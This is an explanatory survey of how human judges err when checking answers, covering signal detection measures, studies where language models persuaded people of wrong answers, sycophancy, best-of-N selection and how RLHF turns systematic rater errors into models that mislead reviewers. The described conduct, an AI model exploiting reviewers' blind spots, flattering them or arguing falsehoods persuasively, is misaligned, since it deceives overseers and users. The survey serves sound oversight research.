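# Human judges in answer verification: how they err and how their errors are exploited

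## What a human check of an answer is and how its accuracy is measured

Answer verification means deciding whether a proposed answer is correct. The answer may be a number, a computer program, a scientific paper or a mathematical proof. A check done by a program with fixed rules is a machine check. Often a person does the checking instead. Journals send manuscripts to referees, software teams have a colleague read each change before it goes in, and AI companies pay people to rate what their models write. A person whose verdict decides whether an answer counts as correct is a human judge, whatever their job title. Some of the mistakes human judges make are regular enough that whoever supplies the answers can exploit them, either on purpose or through training. Describing these patterns requires a measure of how good a judge is, and the percentage of correct verdicts is a poor one.

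### One wrong program, two checks

Suppose someone asks for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and gets one that answers yes for every year divisible by four. The function is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A unit test automatically runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. This function would pass unit tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000, but it would fail a test for 1900 every time, however tidy the code looked.

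A reviewer with five minutes can read the rule itself instead of a sample of its results. If she remembers the exception for century years, she rejects the program in seconds, even if nobody thought to test 1900. She may also notice that the request was vague (does it cover dates before the Gregorian calendar?), which no test will reveal. If she does not remember the exception, she will probably try a year or two, see the right output and approve. Five minutes is too short to read 300 lines carefully, so she samples the results of a program that long too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports this behavior in a pilot study. Participants often judged programs by writing simple unit tests, an average of 2.4 per program, with no complicated inputs. The human check had partly become a machine check, with far fewer tests than the average of 34 that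 came with each programming problem.

The leap-year error is a silent defect, meaning that it passes the visible automatic tests and only close inspection or a targeted test reveals it. Real software has many such defects. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from public software projects. AI agents write patches (proposed changes to the code) for these issues, and the projects' own tests grade the patches. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gave each of the 500 tasks a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the new code must do on every input the specification allows. Around a quarter of the patches by the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test were still flawed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) separates two causes: coverage gaps, where no test runs the affected code, and semantic blind spots, where the tests run the code but accept behaviour that is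 only superficially right. The leap-year tests have a semantic blind spot, since they run the only line of code and still don't detect the error.

### Why people do the checking

Many questions have no machine check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists the fields that have one that is sound and easy to run: mathematics with checkable final answers, code that can be run against tests, and formal proofs that a proof checker can verify. No program can settle whether a drug target is promising, so human raters, or models that stand in for them, judge the answers to such questions.

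People also have to decide what a machine check should test, as someone did in choosing the test values 2023, 2024 and 2000. Ma and colleagues point out that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what a person meant by an informal request. When they had an AI agent write the specifications, only 56% passed their audit. The others usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

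Tests can also reject good work. *RoboBugBench* (2026) reports that 93 annotators screened 1,699 candidate tasks to produce SWE-bench Verified and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests. Adding stricter tests can bring the problem back. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), *SWE-ABS* inspected its strengthened tests for all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them, a new test was tied to the specific behaviour of the reference patch, so a valid alternative could fail. After those tests were revised or removed, the new suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed. Whether those rejections were correct depends on the revised tests, so *SWE-ABS* also manually inspected 100 of the rejected patches.

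### Where human verdicts enter

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that AI oversight "bottoms out in human judgement". Human verdicts enter oversight as direct approval, ratings for training, and gold labels.

Direct approval is the familiar kind of check, in which a person's verdict decides whether one answer is accepted. For example, a reviewer lets a change into the code, or a referee recommends a paper.

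A single rating used for training can influence many later answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kinds of answers people rate highly. Asking a person about every answer produced during training would cost too much, so developers usually first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings, and use its predictions in place of people for the rest of the training. The reward model learns from all the ratings it is given, including mistaken ones.

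A gold label is the verdict that researchers treat as the truth when they measure another judge's accuracy. The other judge is often an LLM judge, a large language model that reads an answer and returns a verdict or a score. Organisations use LLM judges in code review, content moderation and compliance work, largely because AI systems produce work much faster than people can check it (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, *Beyond Accuracy*, 2026). Researchers also use gold labels to check unit tests. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), annotators with more than five years of Python experience re-checked 100 patches that had passed the tests, to see how reliable a pass was. A verdict counts as "gold" mostly because more people spent more time on it. In the reading-comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question,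 while the judges under study had three minutes.

### Two rates and a formula

Two rates describe a judge who can only accept or reject. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts; many papers call it the false positive rate. A perfect judge has t = 1 and f = 0. Neither rate is enough to assess a judge on its own, since a judge who accepts every answer also has t = 1, but has f = 1.

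Someone who relies on the judge wants to know something else, namely how many of the accepted answers are correct. That depends on a third quantity, the share p of correct answers among everything the judge sees. A share pt of all answers is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers (t = 0.8) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3). This value of f is realistic. Wen and colleagues gave students with Python experience ten minutes per program and let them run the code, and the students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs written by a model before any RLHF. If half of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts 400 correct answers and 150 wrong ones, so about 73% of the accepted answers are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are correct, the same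 judge accepts 40 correct answers and 285 wrong ones, and the share falls to about 12%. It falls because there are now 19 wrong answers for every correct one.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, here about 2.7. Even odds become 2.7 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 (p = 0.05) become 2.7 to 19. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct when p = 0.05, a judge needs t/f = 171. With t = 0.8, that means accepting fewer than one in 200 wrong answers. Raising t from 0.8 to a perfect 1 would not be enough, since it increases the ratio by only a quarter.

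*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) subtracts p from the share of accepted answers that are correct and calls the difference verifier gain. For the judge above, the gain is 23 percentage points at p = 0.5 and 7 points at p = 0.05. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls the share itself the precision ceiling, because a producer who keeps attempting the same task and submits an answer the judge accepts cannot, on average, be correct more often than that.

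These measurements assume that the gold labels are correct, but they contain errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of graded steps in mathematical reasoning. If a judge makes no errors but the gold labels are wrong for 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the judge appears to have t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 at p = 0.5. The distortion is much larger at p = 0.05. Among 1,000 answers, 45 correct ones and 95 wrong ones are labeled correct. The judge accepts only the 45 correct answers out of these 140, so its measured true acceptance rate is 32%.

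### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to say yes

A judge can lower f in two ways. One is to get better at seeing the difference between correct and wrong answers. The other is to say yes less often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. It assumes that each answer leaves the judge with an impression of some strength, that correct answers leave stronger impressions on average, and that the judge accepts whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. With "accept" as the yes response, they become

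d′ = z(t) − z(f) and c = −½ [z(t) + z(f)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The sensitivity d′ is the gap between the average impressions that correct and wrong answers leave, and 0 means the judge cannot tell them apart. The criterion c locates the threshold, with negative values for a judge who leans towards yes. The separation is clean only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal width is often doubtful.

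The lenient judge in this table is the one from the worked example. The other two are hypothetical as well.

| Judge | t | f | d′ | c | Accepted answers correct, p = 0.5 | Accepted answers correct, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 73% | 12% |
| Strict, equally able | 0.53 | 0.10 | 1.37 | 0.60 | 84% | 22% |
| More able, neutral | 0.89 | 0.11 | 2.50 | 0 | 89% | 31% |

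A smaller share of the answers accepted by the strict judge are wrong than of those accepted by the lenient judge, but the strict judge also rejects almost half of the correct answers. Overall accuracy does not show this tradeoff. When half the answers are correct (p = 0.5), the lenient judge is right 75% of the time and the strict judge 72%. When only 5% are correct (p = 0.05), the lenient judge is right about 70% of the time and the strict judge about 88%, while a judge who rejects every answer without reading it is right 95% of the time.

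Confusing ability with readiness leads to the wrong remedy. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America complained that radiologists classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the disagreement was a mystery until it was found to be partly due to radiologists using different thresholds. More training in reading X-rays would not have corrected that difference. Radiologists were instead told to go through all images with a low threshold and then re-examine the positives with a high one.

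Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating human oversight of AI as a detection task of this kind, and later experiments suggest that it is useful to measure sensitivity and threshold separately. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some got yes-or-no recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, but the threshold (c) did, an effect that a study reporting only accuracy would have missed. The threshold was 0.19 lower with recommendations than without any AI help, and 0.34 lower when explanations came with them. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but no steadier threshold.

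LLM judges can shift the other way. Chen and colleagues planted errors in an assistant's recommendations and varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. Five LLM judges caught more than 99% of the errors whatever the assistant claimed, but as the claims grew more elaborate, the most susceptible judge's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%.

### Random error and exploitable error

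Two judges with the same f may accept very different wrong answers, which matters once someone adds more judges or a producer starts to adapt. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define random error as error that depends only on whether the answer is right. A human judge might make a random error by misreading a line or clicking the wrong button. A systematic error depends on the question and the answer, for instance on whether the answer contains a certain keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a false acceptance exploitable when the producer can create its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Both papers deal with automatic checkers, but the definitions carry over to people. If a reviewer checks code less carefully when it has neat comments, a producer can learn to add them to wrong code.

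Adding judges averages out random error but not errors that the judges share. If eleven judges each accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones (t = 0.8, f = 0.3), and they vote independently, the majority accepts 99% of correct answers and 8% of wrong ones. When 5% of all answers are correct (p = 0.05), the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 12% with one judge to 40% with the panel. But if f is 0.3 because 30% of wrong answers have a feature that fools every judge and the rest fool none, the panel accepts 30% of wrong answers, the same as one judge. Voting can also make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. One that fools each judge independently with probability 0.6 gets past the majority of eleven about 75% of the time.

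Judges on real panels share many of their errors. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fool at least six of eight LLM judges. He also shows that extra votes lower the share of accepted answers that are correct if they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. His LLM judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Gupta and Joshi report errors for nine leading LLM judges, and these overlap so much that the nine are worth about two independent votes.

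A shared error becomes more dangerous once the producer can respond to it, because the false acceptance rate, f, is then no longer a fixed property of the judge. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. When its errors were random, the false acceptance rate stayed where they had set it, and the models learned more slowly but reached nearly the same performance as with a correct checker. When the checker also accepted answers that were close to the right one, the false acceptance rate climbed to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps, and real performance stalled below the level reached with a correct checker. In some runs performance collapsed even though the rate had started very low.

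## How wrong answers persuade the people who check them

An answer may persuade a judge, whether or not it is correct, because it is confidently worded, long, polished or flattering, agrees with the judge's own view, or cites references that nobody looks up. In a live conversation, the producer can also respond to each of the judge's objections. Researchers have tested most of these features on people, usually by asking them to rate a text or to answer a question after talking to an adviser. The evidence is much stronger for some features than for others.

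### Confident wording and agreement

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some of the texts authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers marked 300 of the texts to estimate the true error rate. The crowdworkers found errors in too few texts in every group, especially the authoritative one. Their error rate was below the researchers' estimate by about 5 percentage points for cautious texts, 16 for texts with no special instruction, and 22 for authoritative texts. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in those with no special instruction, although the researchers found fewer.

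The instructions varied tone experimentally, so this is fairly strong evidence that tone itself misleads raters, although the authors concede that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. The instructions also varied the complexity of the language, but this made no significant difference to the number of factual errors that crowdworkers reported. Polish may still make a text seem better overall. Other raters gave each text an overall score, and the scores rose with both assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and complexity (0.53). These are only correlations, and better texts may simply sound more assertive. The overall scores were also a poor guide to truth, since a refusal to answer lowered a text's score much more than a factual error did.

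Agreement with the judge has a smaller measured effect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to describe how answers differed on 23 features in 15,000 comparisons where a person had chosen between two answers from an assistant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, and truthfulness also helped. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

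The same researchers generated persuasive endorsements of 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. Crowdworkers chose between each endorsement and a correction that explained the mistake, without being able to look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment measures how much convincing text sways people more than how much they like having their own views confirmed. A correct answer also seems to need some convincing prose, since a reward model trained partly on human ratings scored the endorsement above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time.

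### More claims, true or false

Length seems to persuade mainly because a longer text has room for more claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 British adults. They tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions 27% more than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change on a 100-point agreement scale. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinions 41% and 52% more, respectively, in conversation than with a 200-word message.

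The most persuasive settings also tended to produce the least accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, conversations averaged 22 checkable claims, almost 30% of them inaccurate. Across all settings, the average was about six claims, with 16% inaccurate. Being false does not seem to have made the claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims, but it can still mislead a judge who gives false claims as much weight as true ones.

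Judges seem to weigh accurate and inaccurate claims about equally. A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had three weeks' notice and paid time to research the issues. The models were more persuasive than every human group. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' message length and typing speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it lost its lead over the debaters, who had by then had eight hours of coaching. Across conditions, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things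 up (a correlation of 0.05). Some of the models' persuasive effect remained five to ten months later, though the average had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The data do not show why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little to the effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a listener finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Because political opinions have no gold label, the two studies measure what persuades people, not how often they accept a wrong answer.

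The studies disagree about confident wording in conversation. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) counted words expressing extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, used more of these words than human persuaders did, and their use was associated with greater success. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models used fewer such words than people did and were still more persuasive. A confident tone may well hide errors from a rater without being the main reason language models persuade people.

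### Advisers who are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used 30 questions with known answers, so their results bear more directly on answer verification. In one question, a person in a canoe on a swimming pool drops a rock from the canoe into the water, and participants have to say whether the pool's water level rises or falls. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight of water while it is in the canoe but only its own volume once it sinks. In a pre-test, 81% of people got this wrong.

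Each participant answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In most conditions the adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 in the last experiment) that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it and was allowed to lie. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct. Over the first four questions, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each question, and others got no feedback.

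The table shows the share of participants whose final answer to the fifth question matched the adviser's, grouped by the adviser's record on the first four.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Average confidence beforehand | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
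| 3, language model | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 3, the fifth question was always one that the participant had answered correctly and confidently, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was a false acceptance. With feedback, 67% of participants switched to the wrong answer when the adviser had previously been helpful, compared with 21% when they had seen the adviser fail four times. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser, but the helpful adviser's good record left them open to being misled. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% and the helpful one 38%, a difference that could be due to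 chance.

Participants who were unsure of their answer fared worse. In Experiment 1, 61% of them took the adviser's advice even though they had just seen it fail four times in a row and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Given how unsure they were, about 40% would have switched by chance. In Experiment 2, where participants got no feedback, 89% took the advice. They had noticed some of the errors, since over the first four questions they sided with the always-wrong adviser in 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the always-right one. But rejecting some of its answers did not make them more careful with the next one.

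Trust also seems to start high. In Experiment 4, the language model won 83% of disagreements on the first question, before it had a track record. That figure is higher because most of the answers it defended at that point were true. Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust such advisers at first and lose that trust only when they see them fail.

Human advisers were less persuasive than the language model. Across all the questions in Experiment 4, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A perfect record made the model more persuasive but made no significant difference for the humans. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and often knew little about the answer they had to defend. Even when that answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. The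 model's messages were also about four times as long as theirs. Of the participants who had talked to the model, 94% realised it was an AI, so trust in AI could account for part of the gap.

Such trust does not seem to be enough on its own. The one-line hints gave the recommended answer, labeled as coming from an AI assistant, without reasons. In Experiment 3, 17% of participants adopted the hint's wrong answer, compared with 42% after a conversation.

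To see which tactics worked, the researchers sorted 3,563 conversations by the methods advisers used. When a language model flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of winning were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the wins. GPT-5 also flattered less often than GPT-4.5 (in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40%) and was still very persuasive.

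The evidence that citations help wrong answers persuade judges is weaker. Appeals to authority, the nearest category in this analysis, were associated with less success, but not significantly so after accounting for other tactics. A reference might help if the judge never opens it, since it is then in effect one more unchecked claim. However, participants were not supposed to consult outside sources, so the experiments cannot show how often people would have checked a reference.

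People high in need for cognition, the willingness to put effort into thinking things through, were somewhat harder to persuade. The effect was about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale, and its statistical significance was only borderline after correction for the number of traits tested. Feedback had a much larger effect, cutting the always-wrong adviser's success from 48% to 21% in Experiment 3. Participants who rated themselves as more expert gave more correct answers at the start but were no better at resisting bad advice. Most participants were American undergraduates who were not paid for accuracy, so professional judges with something at stake may be more careful.

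### When the truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues found that true answers had an advantage over false ones in argument only under certain conditions. A true answer should be easier to defend, since a false one tends to run into contradictions. If it is, argument would help a judge by raising the true acceptance rate more than the false acceptance rate.

In Experiment 1, where participants were unsure of their answers, advisers won 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones. There was no difference between true and false answers in Experiment 2 either. In Experiment 4, where participants were about 90% confident, human advisers won 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. Language models won 78% and 63% of the time, a difference just short of statistical significance.

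The researchers then pooled 677 disagreements with language models in which the truth of the adviser's answer was independent of its record. For participants who were 50% confident, their analysis predicts success rates of 83% for true answers and 82% for false ones. At 90% confidence, the rates are 77% and 60%. If we take these rates as t and f, the participants are very weak judges. Their acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1.01 at 50% confidence and by 1.28 at 90%, compared with 2.7 for the lenient judge in the earlier worked example.

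The advantage also depended on conversation. In the part of Experiment 3 without feedback, the language model won disagreements over the first four questions 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. For one-line hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Over all four experiments, language models conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a false answer, but only once in 1,467 when defending a true one. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and models instructed to defend day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations.

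Earlier work by Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap between persuading people of true answers and of false ones, but much of it arises because people often choose the true answer without any persuasion. The study paid people for correct quiz answers and paid human persuaders for winning them over. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 88.6% of the time when it was true and 45.7% when it was false. Human persuaders succeeded 85.1% and 35.4% of the time. People who took the quiz alone chose the true answer 70.2% of the time. Compared with that baseline, Claude's truthful advice raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and its deceptive advice lowered it by 15.1.

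That comparison is biased against truthful advice, however, because only about 30% of unaided answers were wrong and could be corrected, while 70% were right and could be spoiled. On balance, Claude's truthful advice corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong, and its deceptive advice spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. For human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%. By this measure, truthful advice was about twice as effective as deceptive advice.

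The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why Liu and colleagues found a larger advantage for the truth. Their participants earned money for accuracy and knew more to begin with, answering 70% of the questions correctly unaided, compared with 49% in Experiments 1 and 2. The difference in knowledge fits the finding that the truth's advantage comes from people who are already confident in the right answer. Jones and colleagues also note larger truth advantages in debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers.

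Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. A judge who wants help with an answer is likely to be unsure about it, and true and false arguments persuade unsure judges about equally well.

It is also unclear whether the advantage comes from the answer being true. A language model may argue better for the answer it would have given anyway, which on these questions was usually the true one. The human advisers' results are some evidence against this, because they defended true answers about as well when they had first got the question wrong (57% success) as when they had got it right (55%). The two explanations have not been separated for language models, and a model whose training had given it a false view might defend that view as well as it now defends the truth.

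## What happens when answers are selected or trained for human approval

The false acceptance rate, f, describes a single verdict on a single wrong answer, but producers usually get more than one chance. They can try again after a rejection, or write many answers and submit only the most convincing. Training can also teach a model what its judges tend to accept. All of these can let more wrong answers through, even if the judge is just as careful.

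### Repeated attempts

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, and a producer who cannot solve a task submits ten wrong answers. If the verdicts are independent, the judge rejects all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. With 22 attempts, that chance rises to 90%.

Retries do the most damage on tasks that the producer cannot solve. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, the producer always gets half right and always gets the other half wrong. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability t = 0.8 and a wrong one with probability f = 0.1. With one attempt per task, she accepts 400 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so 89% of the accepted answers are correct. With up to ten attempts per task, she accepts a correct answer on almost all of the 500 solvable tasks and a wrong answer on about 326 of the others. The share of accepted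 answers that are correct falls to 61%, although t and f have not changed.

The 65% figure depends on why the judge errs. If she errs at random, resubmitting the same wrong answer works as well as writing a new one. If she is fooled by some feature that 10% of wrong answers have, resubmitting a rejected answer won't help, but writing new ones will, and it will work faster once the producer has noticed the feature. If she doesn't understand 10% of the tasks, and accepts every wrong answer on those and none on the rest, ten attempts at a task are no more likely to succeed than one.

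### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, the producer writes N answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Developers often do this with a reward model as the judge, because it improves a model's answers without further training.

How much it helps depends on how the judge's score relates to true quality. Take the score P and the quality G, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and call their correlation r. If the two are jointly normal, then

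G = rP + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of P. Z stands for everything about quality that the score misses. The selection looks only at P, so the winner's Z is still zero on average, and the winner's expected quality is r times the expected highest score among N candidates. For a perfect judge, r is 1 and the expected quality equals that highest score. An imperfect judge therefore delivers r times the gain of a perfect one, as Reddy M and Karmakar prove.

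A perfect judge choosing from ten candidate answers picks one that is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in quality. If the judge's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with quality, the average falls to 0.77, and the judge would need about 570 candidates to match the perfect judge. A simpler formula for this number is N^(1/r²), where N is the number of candidates the perfect judge has and r is the weaker judge's correlation with quality. It gives 10,000 here, but it holds only for very large N. Reddy M and Karmakar found that when N is 16 or less, it can overstate the number of candidates needed by a factor of up to 24.

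In this model, judging errors slow progress but never reverse it. The expected quality of an answer with score P is rP, so as long as r is positive, expected quality keeps rising with the score and every extra candidate helps a little.

The result changes if the judge has an exploitable error. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and 1% are wrong in a way that fools the judge. She scores the answers that fool her highest, then the correct answers, then the other wrong answers. She is excellent at judging single answers, with t = 1 and f = 0.02. But best-of-N picks a correct answer only if the N candidates include at least one correct answer and none that fool her, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.49^N.

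| Candidates (N) | Perfect judge, gain in standard deviations | Normal errors, r = 0.5, gain in standard deviations | Judge with a 1% blind spot, chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.63 | 93% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 90% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | less than 0.1% |

Selection helps this judge at first and then hurts. From 69 candidates on, she would do better to pick an answer at random.

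Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that the quality of the answer best-of-N selects depends only on how average answer quality varies with rank in the judge's ranking. That quality can decline as N grows only if average quality falls towards the top of the ranking. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of the ranking. Judging errors confined to that 1% can therefore decide the outcome while hardly changing the judge's average accuracy, which standard tests of reward models measure.

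Such a downturn can come from a blind spot or from a judge that occasionally makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues analyse a judge whose score is the true quality plus an independent error, where quality has an upper limit. An extremely high score must then include a large error, and a bad answer needs a slightly larger error than a good one to reach the same score. The outcome depends on how much rarer that larger error is. With normal errors, it is so much rarer that nearly all extreme scores belong to good answers, and quality keeps improving towards its limit. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor for each additional unit, good answers keep a fixed advantage and quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student's t distribution, the larger error is almost as likely as the smaller one. An extreme score then carries almost no information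 about quality, and the average quality of the selected answer eventually falls back to that of a random candidate.

Best-of-N selection can lower answer quality further, to below that of a random choice, when the judge's errors vary most on the worst answers. This can happen even if the errors are normally distributed. An example of such a judge would be a person who marks sound work consistently but occasionally gives top marks to nonsense. In one simulated case where quality fell, the judge's ranking accuracy was still 83%.

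It is less clear how often this happens outside simulations. Gui and colleagues examined sets of 32 real answers per question, scored by a range of reward models, and found few declines, all in code generation. Reddy M and Karmakar produced a clear decline in a deliberately simple setting. Their judge scored tiny arithmetic programs by which instructions appeared and how many, without running them. The true quality of the selected program peaked at around 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 at 2,048 candidates. Selecting by running the programs gave 0.83. In a larger and richer set of programs, quality only levelled off. The judges in these tests were automatic, because ranking thousands of candidates by hand would cost too much, so the results apply to people only to the extent that people make similar errors.

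### How RLHF turns a judging error into a training signal

Unlike best-of-N, RLHF changes the model itself. The loop begins with a model writing two answers to the same request. Suppose one is a correct program with clumsy formatting and the other is a neatly commented program with a hidden bug. If 60% of raters prefer the second program because it looks more professional, their error enters the training data, where it looks the same as any other preference.

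Next, developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons. They usually assume that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B))),

where U is the reward that the reward model assigns. To reproduce a 60–40 split, it has to give the defective program a reward 0.41 higher than the correct one, since ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the same thing happens with many pairs of programs, the reward model will learn that neat comments are worth something in themselves, and will apply that to programs no person has rated.

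In the last step, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the new model's answers are from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(U/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the two programs were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the defective one ends up 1.5^10, or about 58, times as likely as the correct one. A modest lean among the raters has become a near certainty in the model's output.

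Random slips do not have this effect. If raters always recognised the correct program but clicked the wrong button 20% of the time, the correct program would still win 80% of comparisons and get the higher reward, so training would still favour it, though less strongly. Similarly, random errors only slowed learning in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Collecting new ratings on the trained model's answers may not correct systematic errors, because raters who preferred neat comments in the first round will probably prefer them in the second.

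The reward model also makes errors, especially on answers unlike those it learned from. The KL penalty is meant to keep the trained model away from such answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. The trained model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward by giving, very rarely, an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores enormously high. The penalty is tiny because the trained model barely differs from the original, and its true quality is no better. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

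The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. But the reassuring part of their result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they doubt that this holds in practice. Independence fails when raters are fooled mainly by one kind of wrong answer. Best-of-N selection is less exposed to the extreme case. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a class of moderately heavy-tailed rewards, the reward best-of-N can reach grows only slowly with N.

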